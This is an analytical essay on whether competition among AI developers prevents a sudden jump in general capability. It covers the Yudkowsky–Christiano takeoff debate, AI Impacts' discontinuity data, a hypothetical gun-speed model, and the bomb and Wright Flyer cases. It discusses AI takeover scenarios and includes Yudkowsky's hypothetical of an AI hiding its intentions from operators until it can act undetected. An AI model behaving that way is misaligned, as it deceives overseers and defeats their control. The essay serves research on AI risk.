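# Whether competition among AI developers rules out a sudden jump in general capability

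## The disagreement and its terms

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for almost two decades about how abruptly it will arrive. Some expect AI systems to improve in steps of roughly familiar size, so that the first one able to do most human intellectual work will follow others that were nearly as good. Others expect AI to remain a useful but limited tool for years, then quickly become far more capable than anything before it, perhaps within a single project. The argument is about general capability, meaning how well one AI system performs across many kinds of intellectual work, including work it was not specifically built for. Researchers call a system with that breadth, at about the human level or above, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

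Much of the case for gradual improvement rests on competition. When many people work hard to improve some measure of performance, the argument goes, they make each small gain as it becomes possible, which leaves little room for one developer to make a large gain all at once. If that holds for AI, a sudden jump in general capability is unlikely as long as many developers compete to improve it.

### From the 2008 debate to the 2021 conversations

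In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was among the first people to write at length about AI escaping human control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, a chain of inventions over decades with no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from human-like to vastly superior in between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also expected the first such machines to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and Paul Christiano became the main defender of the gradual view.

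*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world. The transformation should therefore begin before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

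On the same day, Katja Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) introduced a collection of reasons to expect a jump. Grace leads AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. She was disappointed that the debate had changed so few minds and hoped a written summary would help. She noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. The collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, presents each argument with counterarguments and, for most arguments, lists what evidence would make them convincing.

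Yudkowsky replied in detail three and a half years later. On 14 September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay section by section in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him there that night (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). They resumed on 20 September with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Three of Yudkowsky's replies matter most for the argument from competition:

- The quantity that makes AI dangerous may not be one that developers compete to raise, and it can leap when a system crosses a threshold, a level at which a small further improvement brings a large change in effect.
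- A single key insight can unlock generality, so a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have anything close to 95 percent of the ability.
- Evolution has already made such a leap, between chimpanzees and humans, with what Yudkowsky considers a small change to the design of the brain.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that people will build AGI on purpose. Yudkowsky never expected it to appear as a by-product of other work.

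### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from its past. The group measures the size of the jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. Its example is computer chess. On the rating list it uses, the best program's strength climbed fairly steadily until 2007, when it jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress.

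This method measures a jump relative to the trend it interrupts. If scores on a test have risen by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. If scores had been rising by ten points a year, the same gain would be a two-year discontinuity, which few people would find remarkable. The method also leaves room for judgment, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because someone has to choose which curve to fit to the earlier data.

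The definition excludes jumps that come from counting a new kind of object. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in a single day. AI Impacts considers only measures on which progress was already under way. Among those that people naturally care about, it considers jumps of more than about ten years of progress rare. When it wrote the page, it had verified about five, knew of several other likely ones, and had not finished looking.

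A break in trend is easy to confuse with fast progress, which can be continuous. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with Mount Everest, where each point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that contains no jump, even though AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is hard to classify for the same reason. AI Impacts observes that each turn of such a loop would be only a little faster than the last, so the result would not strictly be a discontinuity, though the difference might hardly matter to people living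 through it.

When powerful AI arrives is a separate question from whether it arrives suddenly. Steady progress will reach the human level next year if AI is already just below it, and a jump could come after forty more years of slow work.

Christiano's recent statements are mostly about speed and dates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He fears that AI will soon automate AI research, which he thought could take from several months to several years. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, by November Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows the current trajectory. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin,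 2026) reports a lower figure for an actual takeover. Christiano is the leading gradualist, and these forecasts do not mean he has changed sides, because the feedback loop he describes can run very fast without any single advance far above the trend.

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence, but writers have used "slow" and "fast" takeoff in incompatible ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano wanted a test that people could check against data, so he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.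 A fast takeoff, in his sense, reaches very powerful AI without that earlier period of visible, very rapid growth.

World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Even in the slow case, then, annual world output would increase as much in four years as it had in all of previous history. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. Christiano expected the most powerful systems to emerge into a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", and he described slow takeoff as the view that AI will change the world sooner.

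Yudkowsky called that last description disingenuous because it is true only if both sides expect superintelligence to come within reach at the same date, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later. Measured from 2021, he said, they expect AI to have its large impact later, not sooner.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines how unusual a fast takeoff would be by the standard of economic history. It searches estimates of world output from before 10,000 BC onward for cases where output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though the records there are sparse.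 The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. The two precedents are ancient and doubtful, enough to show that growth can speed up this abruptly but too few to show how often it does.

The economic test does not track jumps in capability very closely. In a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from one to three times human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, which together with ordinary human growth more than doubled the total, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

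If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only about a third of human output. Total output grew by roughly half over the preceding four years, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential throughout. He expected takeoff to be more gradual in the real economy than in the model, partly because people and machines would complement each other and partly because computing hardware takes time to build.

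Conversely, a large jump in what AI can do might not affect world output for years if regulators and slow-moving companies keep the technology out of use, so output is a poor measure of the kind of leap Yudkowsky fears. He expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI system ends the world, with no boom first.

### How sure each side is

Neither text of February 2018 claims that a jump is impossible. AI Impacts had found no convincing argument that a large discontinuity was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where it considered the base rate, the frequency in comparable past cases, extremely low. But it called the matter "an open question" and its own objections less than decisive. It said its view would shift if it found at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Grace was more tentative.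 She did not find the arguments for a jump compelling, but supposed that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a jump substantial probability.

In the comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano recalled giving fast takeoff a 30 percent probability when he wrote his essay, and he raised this to between 40 and 50 percent. Most of that probability was for worlds that would narrowly miss the four-year doubling in his test. For the most abrupt scenarios, in which AI skips the intermediate stages, his estimate had fallen below 10 percent. This lower figure is a better guide than the 30 percent to how likely he thought a true break in trend was. He also said he would expect an abrupt takeoff if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the systems' capabilities, and then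 suddenly began to do so.

Yudkowsky was far more certain. He called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling of the economy would come before the transformation. He was confident in this outcome rather than in any particular route to it, and he warned readers not to treat his sketch of how an AI might secretly improve itself inside a laboratory as the linchpin of his view. He also granted in advance that historians would be able to find precursors for whatever happened, but denied that this would count against him. This makes his position hard to test on past cases, because if progress was smooth on one measure, he can say that a different measure mattered.

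Defenders of the gradual view hold that competition makes a sudden jump improbable, not that it rules one out, and they disagree about how improbable it is.

### Why the answer matters

The disagreement matters first because it affects how much warning people would get. Astral Codex Ten points out that if systems a little weaker than AGI arrive first and visibly change the economy, researchers can test control methods on them and governments have a reason to act before the most dangerous systems exist. A sudden jump may leave no such opportunity. Researchers would have to work out in advance, without trial and error, how to make the first very powerful system safe, at a time when conventional opinion might still put such a system decades away.

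The disagreement also matters for who ends up in control. A developer that jumps far ahead of its rivals might gain what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. AI Impacts thinks this outcome arguably requires a large discontinuity, as does a scenario in which everything depends on a single deployment. How much effort should go into preparing for either therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is. Under gradual progress, many companies and states would have systems of similar strength, and the result would depend on competition and politics among them. Power would be spread out, but no single developer could make the outcome safe by being careful.

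A developer could gain a decisive lead even if capability grows smoothly. If capability on some measure doubles every three months, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has four times their capability on that measure. Grace likewise thought that a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considered this less likely. Yudkowsky thought the intermediate stage might not help much even if it came. He wrote that somebody might make a good deal of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end, and everyone would still die.

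## Why competition should smooth progress: the example of a faster gun

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of Christiano's argument, a team that can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly worse version one step earlier. If many teams are competing, one of them will already have built that version.

For progress to be smooth, the worse version also has to be worth having. Christiano expects an AI system slightly less powerful than the best one to bring almost as much economic growth and military strength. The best system would then be only a small improvement on the one it replaced.

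Yudkowsky thought this inference plainly invalid. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Later that night Christiano said he had no strong view about how much technology successive systems share. His claim was about what they can do, and he expected earlier systems to have done practically the same things as the dangerous one. Amazon is weak evidence against that claim. It may have had no close equivalent among its rivals, but its sales took decades to reach their present size, and its first customers could already buy the same books elsewhere.

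### Why the easy gains go first

A single AI project can improve enormously overnight. Yudkowsky's example was a system that starts to work only after its programmers hear about batch normalization, a standard technique for stabilizing neural network training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it at the frontier (the best performance anyone has achieved at a given date), because the leading teams have already made the improvements that are easy to find. The remaining improvements are hard or expensive, and large gains are rare.

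AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to some people's expectation of a jump from computing hardware, in which a fairly good system might become vastly better when its developers run it on far more hardware. If extra hardware generally brought outsized gains, it would be odd for every developer to put off adding it. They would have been adding it all along, and would already be using enormous amounts by the time they reached any given level of performance.

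Copying raises a similar worry, because the owner of the first AGI system can run a huge number of copies with little extra effort, which looks like a sudden leap in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a new audio player. The player can spread to millions of machines, but each already has a slightly worse one, so the gain is only the difference between the two. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how it could create one.

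The argument applies to contested measures, which several well-funded groups are trying to improve at the same time. A measure that nobody is trying to improve could still jump suddenly. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot-tall marshmallow unicorns, which could rise sharply as soon as one rich person took an interest.

Christiano's sharpest version of the argument is about money. Suppose a developer can raise, say, $100 billion to train an AI system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising $50 billion to train a system that would merely transform the world, because it would have earned enormous sums before the stronger system appeared. A rival could also have spent less, earlier, to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize the later project's resources. Anyone who predicts that one project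 will win through a sudden, large jump in capability therefore has to explain why nobody built the weaker system first.

Winning the smaller prize for half the money would take more than half as much technology, or the system would be weaker. If the price of computing halves every year, $50 billion spent six months earlier buys about 35 percent as much computing as $100 billion spent later. The argument therefore works only if a system trained on roughly a third of the computing is valuable enough to repay its cost within months. Yudkowsky also objected that a developer that cannot make its system safe at full power cannot use it at full power, so the cheaper, earlier system may never yield the military advantage that Christiano described.

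### A gun worth a hundred times more above 500 m/s

Thresholds are a problem for this argument. Boats may improve steadily for a long time before one can reach the next island. If general capability has a similar threshold, steady technical progress could still suddenly change what AI is worth or what it can do to the world.

AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical example in which guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel just above 500 m/s than just below it, and extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Guns in the example currently reach 100 m/s. Manufacturers can charge a hundred times as much for a 500 m/s gun, so they are willing to build it even when it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it goes on sale, buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so they are hardly better off than before.

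In this illustration, whose numbers are not from AI Impacts, an ordinary gun is worth 1 to its buyer and a fast gun is worth 100. A fast gun initially costs 10,000 to make, and general progress in metals and machining halves that cost every year. Anyone who makes one loses money until the cost falls to 100, which takes about 6.6 years because 2^6.6 is roughly 100. Competing manufacturers then start production immediately, and competition keeps the price close to the cost. The table compares this with a world in which nobody tries to build the gun until it costs 10.

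| Years from the start | Cost of a fast gun | Buyer's net gain if manufacturers compete | Buyer's net gain if nobody tries until the cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.6 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 8.6 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| 10.0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

By year ten the buyer is 90 better off with or without competition. Competition spreads the gain over more than three years, whereas without it the whole gain arrives with the first gun. The change is still fast with competition. One week after manufacturers break even, the net gain is about 1.3, more than an ordinary gun is worth, and a year later it is 50.

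Christiano judged real technologies the same way, by comparing their value with their cost. If an industry spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its annual profit then went from nothing to $1 billion, he would not be very surprised. He would be surprised if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, and more surprised if someone spent $100 million and took over the world. He allowed for luck, so a tenfold return would not trouble him in a case that people had picked out because it worked well.

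AI Impacts calls its gun example "a theoretical argument" and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The one real case it offers is nuclear weapons, which it considers a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Large jumps are rare in its records, which supports the gradualist view but does little to confirm that competition is the reason. If competition smoothed value but not technical performance, technical jumps should be noticeably more common than jumps in value, and there are too few cases to tell whether they are.

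### Bullet speed jumps anyway

In both worlds, the speed of the best gun goes from 100 to 500 m/s in a single step. If earlier guns had improved by 10 m/s a year, that step would be a 40-year discontinuity. No manufacturer closes the gap gradually, because a 300 m/s gun is barely more useful than a 100 m/s gun and costs more to make. AI Impacts acknowledges that, in its own example, bullet speed may make a large jump without a jump in value to buyers.

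Someone standing in front of the gun cares about the speed of the bullet, not the manufacturer's profit. The danger from AI may likewise depend on what a system can do, in which case a smooth rise in its value net of cost offers no reassurance. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that wants to act against its operators but waits while it can hide only 95 percent of what its actions mean, because it does not want to get caught. It acts once it is certain that it can hide everything. The system that waits and the system that acts might be almost identical in ability and earn their owners the same income.

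High cost limits the danger somewhat. When fast guns first become worth buying, one costs as much as a hundred ordinary guns. An AI system that barely earns back its running costs would likewise be too expensive to run in vast numbers. This helps only if the threat depends on many copies working together.

Gradualists can reply more convincingly that the leap in bullet speed depends on the example's artificial assumption that speeds between 100 and 500 m/s are almost useless, so nobody pays for them. If customers valued every increase, manufacturers would sell guns that fire at 150, 200 and 300 m/s, and speed itself would rise in smaller steps. Whether competition smooths AI capability therefore depends on whether partly general systems are useful enough to sell.

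Yudkowsky doubted that incomplete versions of a technology are always valuable. He said that a self-driving car that copes well with 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless economically, and he thought that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had few applications because it was likewise not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still unintelligent, and that gaps in what it covered mattered much less. If he is right, each gain in intelligence makes the product somewhat more useful, so developers have a reason to pay for it, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that most of the value appears when the last gaps close.

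Human-level ability might itself be a threshold. Where people do most of the work, a machine that goes from slightly worse than a human to slightly better could suddenly become much more valuable, because employers would then have reason to switch to it. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task, so machines don't overtake people at a single moment. The group would reconsider if the whole human range turned out to be very narrow on some dimension of ability that matters almost everywhere.

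Even so, particular abilities could jump while overall usefulness rises smoothly. A self-driving car has to be adequate at every part of driving before it can replace the driver. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts points out that new technology usually assists people before it replaces them, as navigation software already does for drivers, which spreads the improvement over time. It concedes that some abilities can't be used to assist people. For example, a computer may react much faster than a human, but a driver who is still steering can't use that speed.

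### What the gun makers need to know

The smooth path in the example depends on manufacturers knowing that guns become so valuable above 500 m/s. If they don't know this, nobody starts production at year 6.6, and the gain arrives all at once when somebody happens to build a fast gun for another reason. Yudkowsky thought that real institutions often ignore gains they could foresee. He wrote that a world that acted on such forecasts would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19, because somebody would have calculated how much a fast vaccine was worth in a pandemic.

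Partial doubt has nearly the same effect as ignorance. Suppose each manufacturer thinks there is a one in ten chance that reaching 500 m/s matters. A fast gun is then worth only about 10 in expectation, so a cautious manufacturer waits until the cost has fallen to about 10. If 500 m/s does matter, the first gun brings a net gain of about 90, just as if nobody had been trying, even though every manufacturer acted sensibly. Gun makers could avoid this by building one expensive prototype as a test, since the loss on one gun is small compared with the profits on thousands. This is harder in AI because, as AI Impacts notes, most of the effort goes into developing the first system and further copies cost little, so a test may cost nearly as much as the product.

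Manufacturers also need to know how to develop the faster gun. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Christiano's argument assumes everybody with money knows which line of research leads to AGI. If they don't, one group could spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if the field is spending vast sums on AI in general. Competition in the field as a whole would then do little to smooth progress on that approach.

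Several groups must also be able to pay. A lone manufacturer has no rival to overtake it if it waits, and in the example a delay of about three years is enough to turn gradual progress back into a sudden jump. Yudkowsky pointed to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, which held a lead, as Intel had before it, even though competitors were investing billions. Christiano accepted that a company could still pull ahead in an industry that spends hundreds of billions, but considered it hard. He thought few people cared much about overtaking TSMC, because the prize was tiny compared with the sums at stake in advanced AI.

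Competition smooths progress only if spending grows gradually, because even a crowded field can leap forward if all its developers multiply their budgets at once. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose board sees one exciting result and decides to put $100 million into scaling up the system. In his scenario, slightly worse systems had existed, but none had impressed anyone enough to justify the money. Christiano expected investment to climb into the trillions well before the most dangerous systems appeared, which would leave little room for such surprises. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research and development spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

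Finally, whoever builds the intermediate version must be able to profit from it. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow institutions to block much of that profit. He said that by 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went to getting permission to sell it. He thought that people profit from cleverness only when they have enough of it to get around the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been illegal, while Bitcoin was different enough to escape regulators for years. If AI works the same way, the developer who spends half as much six months earlier may earn nothing, which would remove the incentive that smooths progress. Christiano thought that some countries might refuse to build things but found it improbable that the whole world would. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining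 equipment among the areas where AI could raise output.

This objection is strongest for products that need official approval. It is weaker for software that companies can use themselves, and weakest for AI research, where a developer can profit from a better tool without selling it to anyone.

### Whether crowded markets act early

Yudkowsky also tested the argument on financial markets. If competition makes people act early on what they foresee, it should do so there. Anyone who expects a share price to fall can sell or bet against the share within minutes, and far more people can do that than can build cars, chips or AI systems.

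On 20 September 2021 he observed that markets were falling sharply around Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer whose troubles he had been reading about for several weeks. If the smoothness argument held, far-sighted investors would have been selling throughout those weeks, and the price would have fallen gradually. He added that markets should also have reacted earlier to Covid and, before that, to the trouble in mortgages. He asked why AI's economic impact, which no one trades on an exchange, should come early and smoothly when even markets move late and sharply.

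Christiano answered the next morning with figures. The market had fallen 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, so the gradual fall was larger than the sudden one. Yudkowsky replied that 2 percent was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings in shares closely tied to Evergrande. Christiano's figures addressed the market as a whole, but not those shares or the cases of Covid and mortgages.

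However, a price can fall suddenly even if investors were not slow to see the risk. Suppose a share is worth 100 if a company survives and 50 if it fails, and investors correctly see a 10 percent chance of failure. They will pay 95, and if the company then fails, the price will drop to 50 in a day. Yudkowsky had read about Evergrande beforehand, but people also read about many dangers that come to nothing, and a fair test of whether investors are slow would have to count those too. This defence of the markets doesn't support the smoothness argument, because it allows a large jump even when investors make no mistakes. The investors are like the gun makers who gave 500 m/s a one in ten chance.

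When markets react late, a longer delay produces a larger jump. In the gun example, if manufacturers start one month after they could have broken even, buyers immediately get a net gain of about 6. A delay of three months makes it 16, and a delay of a year makes it 50. A delay of several weeks, like investors' delay in reacting to Evergrande, would therefore cause only a small jump, while a year's delay, like the one over mortgages, would cause a large one. These figures assume that costs halve once a year. If costs halved every month, as they conceivably might once AI was doing much of the research, a one-month delay would produce a jump of 50.

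## The atomic bomb and the Wright Flyer

Christiano asked Yudkowsky which real technologies had advanced as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects AI to. They discussed the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' Flyer, which made the first powered flights in 1903. Many people were already spending money on destroying targets and on moving people around when one project in each field did something the others had not come close to doing. Christiano accepts the bomb as an extreme case, but he thinks the Flyer supports his view.

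### A huge jump in power, a smaller one in value

Engineers compare explosives by the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of each. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. The earlier rate amounts to one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, the bomb's 2,250-fold increase, or about eleven doublings, would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies updated until 2020, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

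The cost of destruction changed much less. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimated that during the war, and probably for several years afterward, a nuclear weapon cost about as much to make as conventional explosives of the same power. At his figure of $25 million per bomb, a 20,000-ton bomb cost $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent.

Christiano also compared the bomb with firebombing, which he estimated cost about $10,000 per death. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. If the two bombs dropped on Japan killed 100,000 people each, as he assumed, that also comes to $10,000 per death. Estimates for the two cities together range from about 110,000 to 210,000 deaths, so the true cost per death may have been nearly twice as high. He presented these numbers as rough and asked readers to correct them, and AI Impacts also calls the evidence on cost-effectiveness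 weak.

By 1950 the United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, and Christiano estimates that they were about ten times cheaper than conventional bombing. As in the example of the faster gun, most of the gain came after the weapon first became worth making. Still, the bomb's advantage grew tenfold in about five years, while an economy that doubles every 20 years would have grown by less than a fifth in that time.

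Price per ton also misses part of what changed. Air forces had already destroyed cities with conventional bombs, but each city took a whole campaign, while one plane with an atomic bomb could do it in one mission. A commenter on Christiano's post therefore proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, saying sarcastically that one could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially if it showed destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry.

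Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be enough to overpower every rival and that a two-year lead would not. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, slightly more than four years before the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, but it did not subdue the Soviet Union in that time. Readers of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* disagreed about why. Some thought the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Others pointed out that it still had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948 and that jet fighters could have shot down the slow planes that carried them.

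One of the sceptics added that this makes the bomb a poor model for AI. Producing enough uranium and plutonium for a large arsenal took years, whereas a developer can copy software as soon as it works. If so, the bomb's effects built up gradually partly because of this production delay. AI might not have a similar delay, or might have one only to the extent that computing hardware is scarce.

### Why nobody built a weaker bomb first

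Christiano thinks physics ruled out a slightly worse bomb that would still have been worth having. Matter stores energy in only a few ways, and there is a huge gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear fuels. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, to sustain itself. A weaker or less reliable bomb would therefore not have been much cheaper.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, to show how little a near miss can be worth. He noted that an almost critical reactor existed about an hour before the critical one.

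Christiano concludes that the gradual view made no strong prediction about the bomb, and he considers the case for a jump much stronger for the bomb than for any other technology. His conclusion is reasonable because he bases it on facts about energy that physicists could have stated in advance. His reasoning also suggests testing other technologies by whether a cheaper, weaker version does a useful part of the same job. Language models pass this test today, because developers sell small, cheap ones alongside their best. Yudkowsky would reply that those models are not weak versions of what he is worried about.

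### Who could have paid for it

Christiano called the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible", a case where somebody spends the equivalent of $100 billion for a chance at overpowering everyone else. He also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the country that spent most on weapons. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world combined, and that the project took a large fraction of its arms budget. Almost immediately, he corrected the American share to about 35 percent of world munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project's share to only a couple of percent of American munitions spending.

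The corrected figures are about right. The economist Raymond Goldsmith estimated in 1946 that the United States produced a little under 40 percent of the main warring countries' arms from 1940 to 1944, and about 45 percent in 1943 and 1944. The project cost $2 billion, or $23 billion in 2018 dollars by Grace's figure. That was about 1 percent of the roughly $185 billion of munitions the United States produced between mid-1940 and mid-1945, or closer to 2 percent on Goldsmith's narrower definition, which covers only combat weapons.

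The correction weakens Christiano's point. Again by Goldsmith's estimates, $2 billion was roughly 4 percent of what Germany or the Soviet Union spent on arms from 1940 to 1944. Both had much less industry to spare, and Germany was under heavy bombing, but either could have afforded the sum. If the bomb had taken most of the biggest spender's resources, nobody else could have built it, and the jump would be weak evidence about fields with several rich competitors.

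Lack of knowledge explains more of the jump. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. Grace observes that by the time people understood that a nuclear weapon was possible, it was already well worth a huge effort to build one. Nobody had been able to start earlier on a smaller scale, so the whole gain was available to whoever moved first.

Even after 1938, governments did not know which new weapon was worth funding. During the war they paid for many, including germ weapons and bats carrying small firebombs. As one reader of Christiano's post put it, the important secret was which one would work. The atomic bombings of Japan revealed that secret to everyone.

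### Secrets and thin investment

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for something valuable that could be discovered now but that few people know or believe. He thinks innovation has slowed partly because people have come to assume that every truth is either already common knowledge or impossible to discover, so they don't look for secrets.

Yudkowsky repeated his complaint that Christiano assumes everybody knows the way to AGI. He said that he had written science fiction about a world without secrets, but that in the real world, major advances often come when people disagree about which designs will succeed and few of them are working on the right one.

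Yudkowsky reads both historical cases this way. Many groups did military research in the 1940s, but very little of that research was on chain reactions. People spent large sums on transport around 1900, but hardly any of it on machines like the Flyer. Total investment in a field is therefore a poor guide to how many groups are working on the approach that will produce the advance. Yudkowsky thinks investment in that approach is very often too small to guarantee that two projects overlap, and he put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the same class. He warned that trillions of dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the dangerous system turns out to be a strange prototype developed outside the mainstream.

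The Flyer had a rival whose story fits this reading quite well. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine, while the Wrights had spent about $1,000. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. The two projects had the same goal but did not overlap in the way that matters, because Langley's had not solved the problem of control.

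Yudkowsky granted that AGI might come from further work on an approach that was once secret and now has many competitors. He thought it less likely, but possible, that AGI would lie in exactly the direction everybody was already pursuing, and he objected to treating that as the default. He said that smooth progress through many small improvements has precedents, but mostly in particular industries such as chipmaking, where many firms compete and agree on what to improve next.

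### From the Flyer to the Atlantic

Christiano answered that the Flyer did not matter much when it appeared. Someone had to make it far better before it was important, and by then aviation had become an industry with many competitors. He thinks this is closely related to why so few people worked on flight in 1903, since there was little to gain from being first. In his view, innovations generally start small and grow into industries, so a secret that one or two people can find is usually worth little when they find it.

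He later split this into two claims, either of which would make an important leap from a small project unlikely:

- Doing anything valuable usually takes a great deal of work. He called this a strong regularity in the history of technology.
- Larger rewards attract more people. He considered this slightly less reliable, because it concerns how people behave.

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but he thought this wasn't enough to establish Christiano's conclusion. A project may need 20 or even 200 people, he said, and core research teams often stop getting better beyond about 50. Christiano's conclusion would follow only if AGI cost something like $100 billion and several groups had first spent $10 billion and already gained large benefits from it.

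The record of flight mostly supports Christiano. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, and the first planes covered only hundreds of feet at a time. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress, when a British research plane set a record 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956. The Flyer itself doesn't count as a jump because it is the first entry in the series. This excludes exactly the kind of event Yudkowsky had in mind, but progress after the Flyer did start slowly.

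By contrast, shipping companies had been making their transatlantic passenger liners gradually faster for about eighty years, and the fastest held a title called the Blue Riband. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic nonstop in about 16 hours, at around four times the record speed for liners. AI Impacts measures this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in how fast a military load could cross the ocean.

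Grace attributes this jump to the range of planes. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But a plane's speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster as their range grew, so sixteen years of ordinary improvement entered the record in one day.

Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in crossing speed, and competition did not prevent it. Liner companies already competed on speed, but none of them could have closed the gap by building a slightly faster ship. Several teams of airmen were also racing for a newspaper's cash prize, which affected who won but not how far a plane had to fly. The jump brought little immediate benefit, however, and liners kept their customers for decades after losing the speed record. Alcock and Brown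 flew a converted bomber with no room for paying passengers, and regular passenger flights across the North Atlantic by plane began only in 1939.

### How often technologies jump

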